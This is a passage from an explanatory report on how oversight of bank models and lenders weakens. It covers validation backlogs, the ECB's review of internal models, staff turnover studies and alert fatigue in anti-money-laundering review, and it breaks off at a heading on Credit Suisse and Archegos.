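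Finally, somebody has to fix the fault by the deadline and prove that it is fixed. The finding should stay open until the validator has seen the repaired model work. If the bank closes it because the model's owner has promised a fix in the next version, the finding disappears from the overdue list while the fault remains. Under the OCC handbook, internal auditors should verify that validations happen on time and that the inventory is complete. Auditors can also reopen a sample of closed findings and ask to see the repairs.

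### When an adjustment replaces a repair

A bank can also correct a model's forecasts by hand. Suppose the car-loan scorecard predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and 3% do. Rebuilding it could take a year, so the bank multiplies every forecast by 1.5 in the meantime. This corrects the predicted number of defaults but not any errors in how the scorecard ranks borrowers. And if the monitoring reports compare only the adjusted forecasts with actual defaults, they no longer show that the original model is wrong.

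The OCC and Federal Reserve saw this danger in 2011. They accepted cautious adjustments but warned against letting them discourage a bank from improving the model. An adjustment may also stop being cautious as conditions change. The agencies wanted banks to compare both the original and adjusted forecasts with what happened, which keeps the fault in the model visible.

Adjustments are often the right response to a sudden shock, because the data needed to rebuild the model don't exist yet. They are likely to remain common. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025), reports the PRA's concern that banks now face credit risks their loan-loss models were not built to capture. If each adjustment had an expiry date, someone would at least have to decide whether to renew it or rebuild the model.

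### How a backlog grows

A bank can fall behind even if its validators do every review properly. Suppose 300 reviews come due each year and 30 validators complete 10 each, which is just enough. Then the number of reviews grows by 10% a year. Each year a fifth of the validators also leave, and their replacements work at half speed for the first year. The 24 who stay complete 240 reviews and the six newcomers complete 30, so the team can do 270.

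| Year | Reviews due | Reviews completed | Backlog at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 270 | 60 |
| 2 | 363 | 270 | 153 |
| 3 | 399 | 270 | 282 |

By the end of the third year, the backlog is more than a year's work. If the validators take reviews in order of their due dates, a review due then will wait a little over twelve months.

This calculation treats every missed review as still owed. If the bank lets one late review count for two years, the overdue list is shorter, but 129 of the 399 reviews due in the third year still don't happen in that year. The team could also avoid a backlog by cutting the average effort per review by about a third. The bank would then report that every review was on time, but its validators would probably miss more faults.

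The figures also show how far different remedies would go:

| Change from the first year on | Backlog after one year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 153 | 282 |
| No validators leave | 30 | 93 | 192 |
| The bank hires ten extra validators once | 10 | 13 | 52 |
| Half the models move to a review every two years | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| The number of reviews stays at 300 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

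Keeping every validator would help, but the backlog would still reach 192 because the number of reviews keeps growing. Hiring ten people, a third of the original team, nearly solves the problem for two years, but then the backlog rises again. Reviewing half the models less often has a similar effect. To stop the backlog for good, the bank has to increase its validation capacity as fast as the number of reviews grows, or limit that number and make up for the time lost to turnover.

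Growth of 10% a year is plausible for some banks but not for all. Deloitte found that large banks had an average of 365 models in their inventories, far more than in 2023, while the averages at small and medium-sized banks had fallen slightly. These averages leave out the biggest inventories, one of which held 3,774 models. Some of the growth comes from banks finding models they already had, which improves oversight but adds to the queue of reviews.

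Banks hope that automation will speed up validation. In Deloitte's survey, 26% of banks said it had significantly improved the efficiency of validation so far, while 36% said it had made no difference. Banks can also reduce the workload by retiring models, and experts quoted in *New BoE rules could force banks to cull multiplying models* expected that broader British rules might leave them little choice but to do so.

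### The European Central Bank's review of 65 banks

The largest body of public evidence on the problems that banks' in-house checks miss comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's most important banks. In 2016 it began a multi-year review of the models these banks use to calculate capital requirements. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks were supposed to be validating them regularly.

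The review produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. About 30% of them were in the top two of four severity grades. The ECB's teams made at least one severe finding in 67% of the investigations of default-probability models for consumers and small businesses, and in 95% of the investigations of models that estimate how much a bank loses after a default.

The ECB also looked at the general arrangements for credit models at 55 of the banks. It found 45 outright breaches of the rules at 21 banks, and 14 of these concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked some of the necessary tests or had no adequate numerical thresholds for judging the results. Some validators were not independent enough. Validation was also a weak point for models of counterparty risk, the risk that a trading partner fails to pay. Every investigation of these models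 produced at least one finding on validation or governance, and 60% produced a severe one.

These faults affected how much capital the banks needed. Supervisors set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets by 12% for the models it examined, or about €275 billion. At the Basel minimum of 8%, this comes to €22 billion of additional capital.

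The ECB had a strong way to stop banks from closing findings by only promising repairs. It issued or prepared 253 formal decisions, and 74% of them restricted how the bank could use a model or required changes to the model's results, often by raising the capital requirement. A restriction usually stayed in force until the ECB confirmed in writing that the bank had completed the related repairs, so delay could cost the bank money. The repairs were still slow. Only a quarter of the deadlines were shorter than a year, and about a third were longer than 18 months.

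The banks had neglected their models less badly than the number of findings suggests. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear. It also chose the most important credit models, so the results don't describe a typical model. It concluded that banks could keep using their models, some with restrictions.

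The ECB's review is good evidence that serious faults can survive approval and years of internal checks. It is weaker evidence that oversight gets worse over time, because the ECB's teams looked at the models only once. A fault they found in 2018 might have developed after approval, or everyone might have missed it from the start. The ECB also thought, but could not demonstrate, that the banks' modelling choices generally affected capital more than the quality of their validation arrangements did.

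### British banks under SS1/23

Britain's own model risk principles, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applied them to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It required these banks to assess themselves against the principles before the start date, update the assessment at least once a year, and prepare plans to fix any shortcomings.

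The PRA has said more about what is wrong than about how many banks are affected. According to the accounting firm PwC, it announced in January 2025 that it would treat the quality of the models banks submitted for approval as a sign of how well they managed model risk. That October it discussed AI models with 21 firms (PRA, 2025) and presented the problems with tiers and inventories. In January 2026 it was still telling the heads of British banks that any bank with known shortcomings "should prioritise remediation" (Gerken and Wallis, 2026, *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*), and it sent the same message to foreign banks operating in the UK (Jackson and Scott, 2026, *International Banks Supervision*).

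These letters show that some banks had unfinished work 20 months after the principles took effect, but not how many. The lenders that met with Oliver Wyman reported gains, including boards that pay more attention to model risk. They also reported significant increases in staff, partly because the principles had brought more models into scope. The same growth in workload causes the backlog in the example above, but these lenders were also hiring.

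### What the surveys measure

Published figures on overdue validations are hard to find. Surveys usually measure how often banks validate their models, not how many validations are overdue. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, banks reported validating 39% of their models every year, 35% every two or three years, and 27% every five years, only once, or never (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

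A bank may sensibly choose a long review interval for a minor model, and if it plans a review every five years, it isn't late in the fourth year. But Deloitte's figures include models that banks never validated or never revalidated. These models have no next review date, so they can't appear on a list of overdue revalidations.

ProSight's 2026 survey found better results for the most important models. More than 75% of the institutions reviewed their top-tier models every year, and about three quarters fully revalidated them at least every two years. Banks of all sizes also said they had too few staff. These answers suggest that banks keep up the reviews of their riskiest models and cut back on the rest. This is reasonable if models are assigned to the right tiers, so the PRA's evidence of incorrect tiering is more worrying.

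### Calendar or trigger

Many bankers object that a fixed review schedule wastes effort. Validators may spend weeks on a stable model that affects few decisions while a more important one waits. The evidence on drift supports this objection, since a model's age is a poor guide to when it needs revising. Grant Thornton's *Model risk*, a consultancy's advice to banks, recommends skipping some full validations when monitoring shows that a model is performing steadily. Nearly a third of the institutions in ProSight's survey already set no review schedule for their lowest-risk models, and the 2026 US guidance no longer calls for an annual review of every model.

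The alternative is to revalidate only after a trigger, such as a change to the model or a monitoring result beyond a set limit. A trigger can bring a review forward by years, but only if the monitoring can detect the fault. The population stability index misses some faults, and default counts arrive late. Someone must also set the limits in advance. The PRA found that banks often linked the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but mostly set no numerical limits in their policies.

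The people who monitor models also often lack independence. Deloitte found that the monitor was most often the model's owner or developer, at 30% of banks each, compared with 10% for the validator. These people would decide whether to report a problem that might take their own model out of use. A trigger that should have gone off and didn't is also harder for an auditor to spot than a missed review date, because it leaves no obvious trace.

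Banks can combine scheduled reviews with triggered ones. Suppose a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, and every review finds it. With annual reviews, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, and with reviews every three years, for 18 months. If a bank keeps the three-year schedule and adds triggers that catch 60% of faults at once, the other 40% still go unnoticed for 18 months on average, but the overall average falls to about seven months. That is nearly as good as annual review with a third as many scheduled reviews, although the triggered ones take time too. Without the three-year review, nobody would find the remaining 40%.

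This argument for longer intervals applies to models that stay the same between reviews. Some AI models update their own parameters as new data arrive, and many small changes can add up to a model that nobody has validated. The PRA suggested tracking the accumulated changes, and thought that even monitoring every six months might be too slow. It also suggested that banks keep an approved replacement ready and have a way to switch the model off, because such a model could deteriorate too quickly to be repaired.

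## What is lost when experienced staff leave

A bank can complete every review on time and still get less out of each one, because the people who do the reviews change. A validator who checked a scorecard at approval knows things about it that a successor has to rediscover. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, any one member has about a 21% chance of still being there seven years later. If two people know why the modellers made an important choice, and they leave independently of each other, there is a 62% chance that both are gone by then. The same problem arises outside scorecards. Experienced risk managers left Credit Suisse before it lost a huge sum on a single client in 2021, and people have also left the safety teams of AI companies.

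### What a person takes away

A modeller building a scorecard for car loans might leave out the size of the down payment because some dealers inflate the figure to get customers approved. If the file lists only the characteristics in the scorecard, and not the ones the modeller rejected, a new modeller could notice a few years later that down payments would improve the forecasts on past data, add them, and let those dealers game the scorecard.

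Staff never record some weaknesses in the file because everybody on the team knows them. For example, a scorecard may work badly for self-employed people, so staff have always reviewed their applications by hand. Once the last person who remembers the reason has left, the manual review looks like an unnecessary expense.

Experienced staff also know which warnings matter. The population stability index might rise every January, when dealers hold sales, and settle by March. Someone who has seen this five times will expect it in January but investigate the same reading in June. A newcomer may investigate every alarm, or may start ignoring all of them after the January ones turn out to be harmless.

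The hardest thing to replace may be the standing to say no to a business line. A validator who has blocked a model before, and turned out to be right, can tell the head of car lending to stop using a scorecard and expect it to happen. A successor has the same formal power, but the head of car lending may appeal to senior managers and win.

Documents can hold some of this much better than the rest:

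| What the person has | What a document can hold | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for modelling choices | Nearly all of them, if the modeller also records the rejected options | Compromises that nobody wanted on file |
| Knowledge of weaknesses | Those that people recognise as weaknesses | Workarounds so familiar that nobody mentions them |
| A sense of which warnings matter | Past alarms, their causes and what staff did | Judgement about an alarm unlike any before it |
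| Standing to refuse | The formal power, and past cases of its use | The reputation that makes a refusal stick |

A bank can test a model's documentation by asking a validator who has never worked on the model to reproduce its results and explain the main choices behind it from the documentation alone. If the test happens before the modeller leaves, the modeller can fill the gaps. Somebody then has to update the documentation whenever the model changes, which is easy to put off because the people who could write the updates have the least need to read them.

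### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

The strongest evidence of what happens when overseers leave comes from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had been trying to get it moved to Dallas since the 1950s. In 1983 the national board agreed, mainly because Dallas had better transport links, and the bank moved within months.

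*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) describes what happened when a regional bank's supervision division moved to Dallas. Of the division's 48 people, 37 quit rather than move, including its chief. Of the 11 who moved, nine were clerical or administrative staff and two were field agents, who divided nearly 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor. The regional bank's president had warned before the move that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

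Rebuilding the staff took years, partly because a federal order to cut jobs at the end of 1983 discouraged recruits. The examiners, who checked the thrifts' books and worked for a separate federal office, did not leave all at once, but the number of examinations still fell and did not recover until 1986. Kandrac and Schlusche (2019), in a presentation of the same study, reported that 43% of the district's examiners in 1984 were trainees, compared with 22% across all districts.

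The reason for the move was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts, which makes it a natural experiment. Kandrac and Schlusche used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, if risky lending rises by six points in the Dallas district and by one point elsewhere, the estimated effect of the move is five points. This estimate is valid only if risky lending would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the move. Risky lending had followed parallel paths in the two groups before the move, which supports that assumption.

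They studied federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same rules everywhere, from the end of 1981 to June 1985. They classed loans on commercial property, loans to buy and develop land, and investments in subsidiaries called service corporations as risky. At the start, these made up about 7.5% of the assets of thrifts in the Dallas district. After the move, that share rose by an average of about 5 percentage points more than elsewhere over the period, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances. The gap kept widening, to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Since the average thrift's capital was only about 3.5% of its assets, modest losses on the extra loans could make it insolvent.

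Oil and property were booming in Texas in the early 1980s, which might also explain the rise. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared the district with other oil-producing states. They also compared Arkansas, where oil mattered little, with neighbouring Missouri, which had little oil and a different supervisor. Each figure is the additional rise in risky investments, in percentage points of assets:

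| Comparison | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas district and all other districts | About 5 | About 3.5 |
| Dallas district and other oil states | 3.0 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 9.1 | 4.7 to 5.0 |

Kandrac and Schlusche used commercial banks as a placebo test, a check for an effect where there should be none. The banks worked in the same towns as the thrifts and could make the same loans, but other agencies supervised them. The study matched two banks to each thrift by size, funding and similar features, and found no statistically significant rise in risky lending. It describes the bank estimates as a thousand times smaller than those for thrifts, but the two sets are probably in different units. If the bank figures are fractions of assets rather than percentages, as their very small standard errors suggest, the rise was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points,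 which is still only about a tenth of the rise at thrifts.

Thrift failures also cost more in the Dallas district. Between 1983 and 1990, closing a failed thrift there cost an average of 81% of its assets, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. After adjustment, the gap between Dallas and the rest was about 30 percentage points. The odds that a failed thrift had been below the minimum capital requirement a year before it closed were three times as high in Dallas as elsewhere, which suggests supervisors there were slow to close insolvent thrifts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on lending, because too few thrifts failed before 1983 to compare with earlier years. But commercial banks in the district were not unusually expensive to close. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche add that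 the less supervised thrifts grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

At the start of 1986, ten other districts agreed to lend a total of 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and the extra risk taken by the district's thrifts stopped growing.

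### From supervisors to validators

The people who left Little Rock oversaw lenders, not models. A thrift's managers could see that nobody was checking and choose riskier loans. A scorecard doesn't respond to the absence of a validator, but the people who work with it might. Once a demanding validator has left, the business line may put off a repair or start using the scorecard for a new product. The study is good evidence for this kind of response, but weak evidence of how many technical faults a new validator would miss.

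It also can't separate the effect of losing experience from the effect of having fewer staff. Two agents could not have supervised 500 thrifts properly, however well they knew them. The end of the episode suggests that staff numbers and authority mattered more than local knowledge, because the extra risk stopped growing even though the 250 visitors came from other districts. That is encouraging for a bank that has lost its experts but can borrow competent outsiders. But the oil and property boom was also ending, which gave thrifts their own reasons to stop adding risk. The visitors also could not undo the risky loans already on the books.

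### The institutional memory hypothesis

Banks may also become careless when staff leave gradually. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, proposed that lending standards loosen as time passes since a bank's last bout of bad loans. Loan officers learn from bad loans which borrowers were riskier than they looked and which contract terms failed to protect the bank. Some of these officers later leave or are promoted, and their replacements have only seen good years. Those who stay slowly get out of practice.

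A bank's loan reviewers judge loan officers largely by how their loans turn out, so they have little evidence to judge by when almost every loan is being repaid. Supervisors and investors have even less information. The checks on loan officers therefore weaken at the same time as the lending.

Berger and Udell tested the hypothesis with data on US banks from 1980 to 2000, including more than 200,000 annual observations of loan growth. They dated each bank's last bust to the year in the past decade when its allowance for bad loans was largest relative to its total loans. Business lending grew about 0.5 percentage points faster with each year since the bust. After five years, that adds up to 2.65 points, a large increase compared with average growth of 6.5% a year. The pattern held in both decades and for banks of every size, after adjustment for the bank's financial health, local income growth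 and the national business cycle.

The evidence from interest rates was more mixed. After five good years, banks with less than $100 million in assets charged business borrowers about a quarter of a percentage point less, as one would expect if officers were mistaking risky borrowers for safe ones. Banks with more than $1 billion in assets barely changed their rates, and senior managers at large banks did not report easing their standards. Berger and Udell suggest that these managers may have noticed the problem and charged more to compensate. That is possible, but rates would also have stayed about the same if officers at large banks had forgotten nothing.

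The main weakness of the test is that Berger and Udell relied on the number of years that had passed, without observing who left, who stayed or what anyone remembered. A bank may also lend more after a few good years because its managers have become optimistic or its competitors are expanding. The results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that departures caused the growth in lending.

Even so, some of the remedies they propose would cost little. Banks could assign junior officers to bad loans for a time, and experienced officers to portfolios that have had no trouble for years. Supervisors could do the same with examiners. A validation team could adapt the idea by assigning newcomers to investigate models that have failed, and veterans to review models that nobody has complained about.

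### Tests that follow the staff

Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2022), in *Labor Turnover and Bank Risk*, used monthly employment records, which Berger and Udell lacked, for staff at Brazilian banks from 2003 to 2019. They matched these to the banks' accounts in each municipality and compared places and periods with different rates of hiring, departure and internal transfer. In their preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in total turnover cut the reserves held against bad loans by 9% of their average, cut profitability by 20%, and raised loan growth by 30%.

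Several details are consistent with lost knowledge causing the harm. Turnover among security guards and maintenance workers had no effect. The harm was greater when loan officers changed or when the newcomers had never worked at a bank, and smaller for some outcomes when staff moved within the same bank. Turnover also affected loans to businesses and farms much more than mortgages, which rely more on standard documents. This is indirect evidence that written information can partly replace memory, although mortgage files differ from the records kept on models.

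The direction of cause is less certain. In the simplest comparisons, most of the harm came with hiring and transfers, and departures alone did not have the expected effects. An expanding bank will hire more and lend more. To avoid this problem, Norden and colleagues used turnover at other local employers to predict turnover at each bank, and in those estimates departures looked harmful too. But a local boom could increase both job changes and borrowing, so the cause remains uncertain. A later version, *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (2025), attributes the effects to the loss of skills and knowledge specific to one employer.

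These studies are mostly about people who make loans. *Skilled Labor Mobility and Bank Default* (Ongena, Heo and Midili, 2025) is more relevant to the people who check those loans. It uses job postings to measure the mobility of skilled staff, and finds that greater mobility made a bank more likely to default. Demand for risk officers accounted for the whole effect, which appeared mainly at banks that were losing more staff than they gained. Legal limits on changing jobs weakened the effect. Job postings don't show what the departing officers knew, but the result suggests that a bank has particular reason to worry about losing its risk staff.

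A busy job market may also encourage risky lending even when no knowledge is lost, because bankers who could easily find work elsewhere have less to fear from dismissal. Kecht and Schneider (2026) report in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk* that a one-standard-deviation improvement in such opportunities raised the growth of lending to riskier companies by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. If this explains much of the connection between turnover and risk, better records would do little to reduce it.

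### When a newcomer is more honest

Long experience with a borrower or a model can also make a person a worse judge of it. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a large bank in Argentina that recommended reassigning borrowers to a new loan officer after three years. The same officers recommended how much to lend to each company and rated the company's risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating could reflect badly on an officer's own earlier recommendations.

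Loan officers' ratings of a company became more optimistic and less informative during their first two years with it. After controlling for other banks' ratings, Hertzberg and colleagues found that by the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1. By the end of the third year, when a handover was close, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default, so the officers had known more than they reported.

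The prospect of a handover was enough to produce this change, which also appeared when the officer ended up keeping the borrower. It did not appear in the bank's computer-generated ratings, which left no room for an officer's judgement. Officers had good reason to report bad news before a successor arrived. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year lost about 15% of the companies in their portfolio, but a downgrade by the successor did two to four times as much damage to the officer's career.

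A validator may be similarly tempted to keep quiet about a fault. If the same person approves a scorecard and revalidates it three years later, reporting a serious fault could mean admitting they missed it the first time. A new validator doesn't have that reason to keep quiet, and the original one may be more candid knowing that somebody else will soon check the scorecard.

Rotation works this way only if the successor can check what the predecessor did. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied one-year crop loans at an Indian bank that also moved its loan officers about every three years. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so officers relied on personal judgement that nobody could verify later. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those made in the last month were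 22% more likely.

Loans also did worse when they were due to pass to a successor but stayed with the same officer because the officer's move was delayed. A lost relationship can't explain that, so the officers had probably taken less care when they expected to be gone before the loan came due. But near the end of their terms, they became less likely to lend to people with past defaults, which a successor could easily look up. Good documentation is therefore useful even before anyone who remembers the model leaves the bank, because it lets a newcomer hold them to account.

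### Planned handovers and sudden departures

After the Argentine bank rotated its officers, successors could still ask them questions, because they all sat in the same building and all but one still worked there at the end of the seven-year study. A newcomer who replaces someone who left suddenly also has nothing to hide, but may not have anyone to ask.

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, compared different kinds of absence at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. They followed the clients of 480 loan officers from 2006 to 2008. In an ordinary month, a client had about a 6% chance of getting a new loan and a 4% chance of missing a payment. Among clients already more than 60 days late, 33% went on to default. The table shows how these figures changed, in percentage points, while the client's usual officer was away or after the officer had left:

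| Reason for absence | Chance to brief a successor | New loans | Missed payments | Defaults among late payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | Little or none | −1.2 | +1.0 | No clear change |
| Maternity leave | Months of notice | −1.0 | +0.8 | +8.5 |
| Resignation | A few weeks, and a reputation to protect | Almost none | +1.2 | No increase |
| Dismissal | Little reason to help | −1.8 | +0.9 | +12.3 |

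Resignations did the least harm and dismissals the most. Drexler and Schoar conclude that turnover does less harm when the departing officer has time to brief a successor and a reason to do it. The resignations fit this well, but there were only 15 of them. Dismissed officers may also have made worse loans to begin with, since defaults were already rising in the month before they left. And defaults among late payers rose sharply when officers took maternity leave, even with months of notice. Those officers had prepared partly by making more loans before they left, which helped clients who needed money but did not help the replacement get to know them.

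When a loan officer fell ill, larger borrowers and those with good credit scores lost much less access to credit than others. This further suggests that recorded information can make up for a missing person. How long the officer had known the client made little difference, even though officers should gain more unwritten knowledge of a client over time.

Handovers can preserve much of what staff know over several years, even if some of them fail. Suppose only one person knows why a scorecard leaves out down payments, and whoever holds that job has a 20% chance of leaving each year. With no handover, the knowledge has a 21% chance of surviving for seven years. The chance rises to 48% if half of all departures include a successful handover, and to 87% if nine in ten do.

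A bank could get much of the benefit of rotation with few of the drawbacks by moving validators between models every few years and keeping the previous validator available during the successor's first review. The successor should write down an independent opinion of the model before the two compare notes. Otherwise, the successor may inherit the predecessor's blind spots along with the knowledge. None of this is possible when someone leaves without notice, so the bank needs a usable written record of the model and a second person who knows it before anyone resigns.

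## Why repeated warnings stop producing action

People who stay in their jobs can also develop monitoring fatigue, a decline in attention or response after seeing many warnings, most of them harmless. It could make reviewers less likely to see a fault and people less likely to act once one is seen, and a correction depends on both. Psychologists have studied the first effect for about eighty years, while evidence on the second comes mostly from inquiries after large losses. One of the most detailed inquiries examined Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 on a client whose risk had exceeded its limits for most of a year.

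### How a warning becomes routine

Banks use software to check transactions for signs of money laundering. The software raises an alert when a transaction looks unusual, and a reviewer either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. A new reviewer with few alerts will look up the customer, read past transactions and perhaps phone the branch. The explanation is nearly always innocent, such as the sale of a house.

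If the number of alerts grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers have less time for each alert and drop the slowest steps first. Calling the branch is slow, but it is also the step most likely to reveal something that isn't already on the screen.

When similar warnings recur, reviewers start to rely on old explanations instead of checking again. Suppose a customer once told the bank that a large cash deposit came from a market stall. The next reviewer finds that note in the file and closes a similar alert because of it, and the reviewer after that does the same. Each closed alert makes the explanation look better supported, although nobody has tested it since the first time.

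Managers may eventually raise the threshold so that the software flags fewer transactions. This can be the right decision, but nobody reviews the transactions that are no longer flagged, so nobody finds out if the new threshold is too high.

Reviewers don't have to be lazy to stop acting on alerts. If one alert in twenty is real, a reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 95% of the time and would look more productive than colleagues who read them.

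### What an overloaded team gives up

Suppose the software produces 10,000 alerts a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours. Twelve reviewers working 140 hours each have only 1,680, so they must either cut each review to about 10 minutes or leave about a third of the alerts unread.

If 5% of the alerts are real, there are 500 real cases to find. The table assumes that a 15-minute review recognises 90% of the real cases it covers. Nobody knows in advance how much worse a 10-minute review would be, so it shows two possibilities:

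| Choice | Alerts read | Real cases found | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire six more reviewers and keep 15 minutes | 10,000 | 450 | 50 |
| Cut to 10 minutes, which still recognises 80% | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Cut to 10 minutes, which recognises only 50% | 10,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Keep 15 minutes and leave a random third unread | 6,720 | 302 | 198 |
| Keep 15 minutes and drop the least suspicious third, of which 2% are real | 6,720 | 391 | 109 |

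Shortening reviews works better than leaving a random backlog of alerts unread, as long as the shorter reviews recognise more than about 60% of real cases. Like hurried model reviews, they also look better on paper, because they leave no unread alerts for an examiner to find.

Raising the threshold works well in this example only because the dropped alerts contain few real cases. The team could test that by reading 200 of them at random each month, which would take 50 hours. It should find about four real cases if the 2% figure is right, and about nine if the dropped alerts are as likely to be real as the rest.

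At 15 minutes each, the 9,500 false alarms take up 2,375 of the 2,500 hours. If the bank could halve them without losing real cases, the same twelve people could review every alert properly and have time to spare.

### How many alerts are false

The assumption that one alert in twenty is real is consistent with an estimate from finance. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, puts false positives at roughly 90% to 95% of alerts on average in the monitoring systems that most financial firms use. This estimate comes from another source, and independent measurements are scarce.

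Even a careful measurement of false alarms would be hard to interpret, because a bank usually treats an alert as false if a reviewer closed it. A real case that a tired reviewer missed therefore counts as a false alarm. Fatigue can make the software look worse than it is, which gives managers a further reason to raise the alert threshold.

The number of closed alerts is also a poor measure of success, because a team can clear its whole queue every month and still give the authorities little useful information. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from an association of large banks, lists providing highly useful information to the authorities as one of three criteria for judging a bank.

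### Attention during long watches

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported whenever it made a double step. They detected fewer double steps after the first half hour.

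Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, as Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or eliminated it. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect, so managers who respond to missed alerts by telling staff to be more attentive are unlikely to solve the problem.

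Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, which they adopted in the 1960s, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence the person demands before raising the alarm. Imagine that every alert gives a reviewer an impression of suspicion. It averages 0 for harmless alerts and 2.5 for real ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer escalates everything above some threshold:

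| Reviewer's threshold | Real cases missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.00 | 31% | 2% |

The reviewer with the higher threshold misses almost three times as many real cases but can still tell the two kinds of alert apart just as well. If that ability had declined instead, the averages for the two kinds of alert would have moved closer together, and both misses and false alarms could have risen.

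In 1963, experiments by Broadbent and Gregory pointed to a higher threshold for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a decline in the ability to detect one. Klein and Feltmate describe a third possibility, that the watcher stops paying attention for a while, perhaps to daydream. Someone who isn't looking reports neither real signals nor false ones, so in the data a lapse in attention is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with reduced ability.

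### Missing what is rare

Signals are also easier to miss when they are rare, even in a short session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for target objects in simulated baggage screening. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of them.

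Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large change, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

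A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible has reason to set a higher threshold. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are real, the reviewer with the lower threshold in the example above makes about 106 mistakes, while the one with the higher threshold makes only 37. But the second reviewer misses about fifteen real cases instead of five. A bank that judges reviewers by their overall accuracy encourages this trade.

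Inattention probably also contributes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds had wandered.

The tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also produced more false alarms. Rewards can help too, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rarity affected performance more than reward did.

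### From the laboratory to the office

Sessions in these experiments last minutes or at most a few hours, but a bank needs its reviewers to stay alert for years. Since a half-hour break restores much of the attention lost during a watch, that loss can't simply accumulate from month to month. The rarity of real cases is a more plausible cause of long-term decline, because time off doesn't make them more common.

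The tasks also differ in that Mackworth's signals vanished within moments, while a bank's alert stays on the screen until somebody closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who can look at an image for as long as they like. Reviewers can also reread a file or ask a colleague if they have time.

Laboratory experiments may overstate how much rarity affects office work. Caruso and colleagues found a much bigger shift in the threshold when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Bank reviewers seldom find out that quickly, and many never do.

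Reporting a problem is easier in the laboratory than at work. A volunteer who reports a target has nothing more to do and nobody to upset, whereas a reviewer who escalates an alert has to write it up and may have to defend it to the colleague who brought in the customer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people are more likely to miss rare faults, but they don't show what people do after noticing one.

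### Credit Suisse and Archegos

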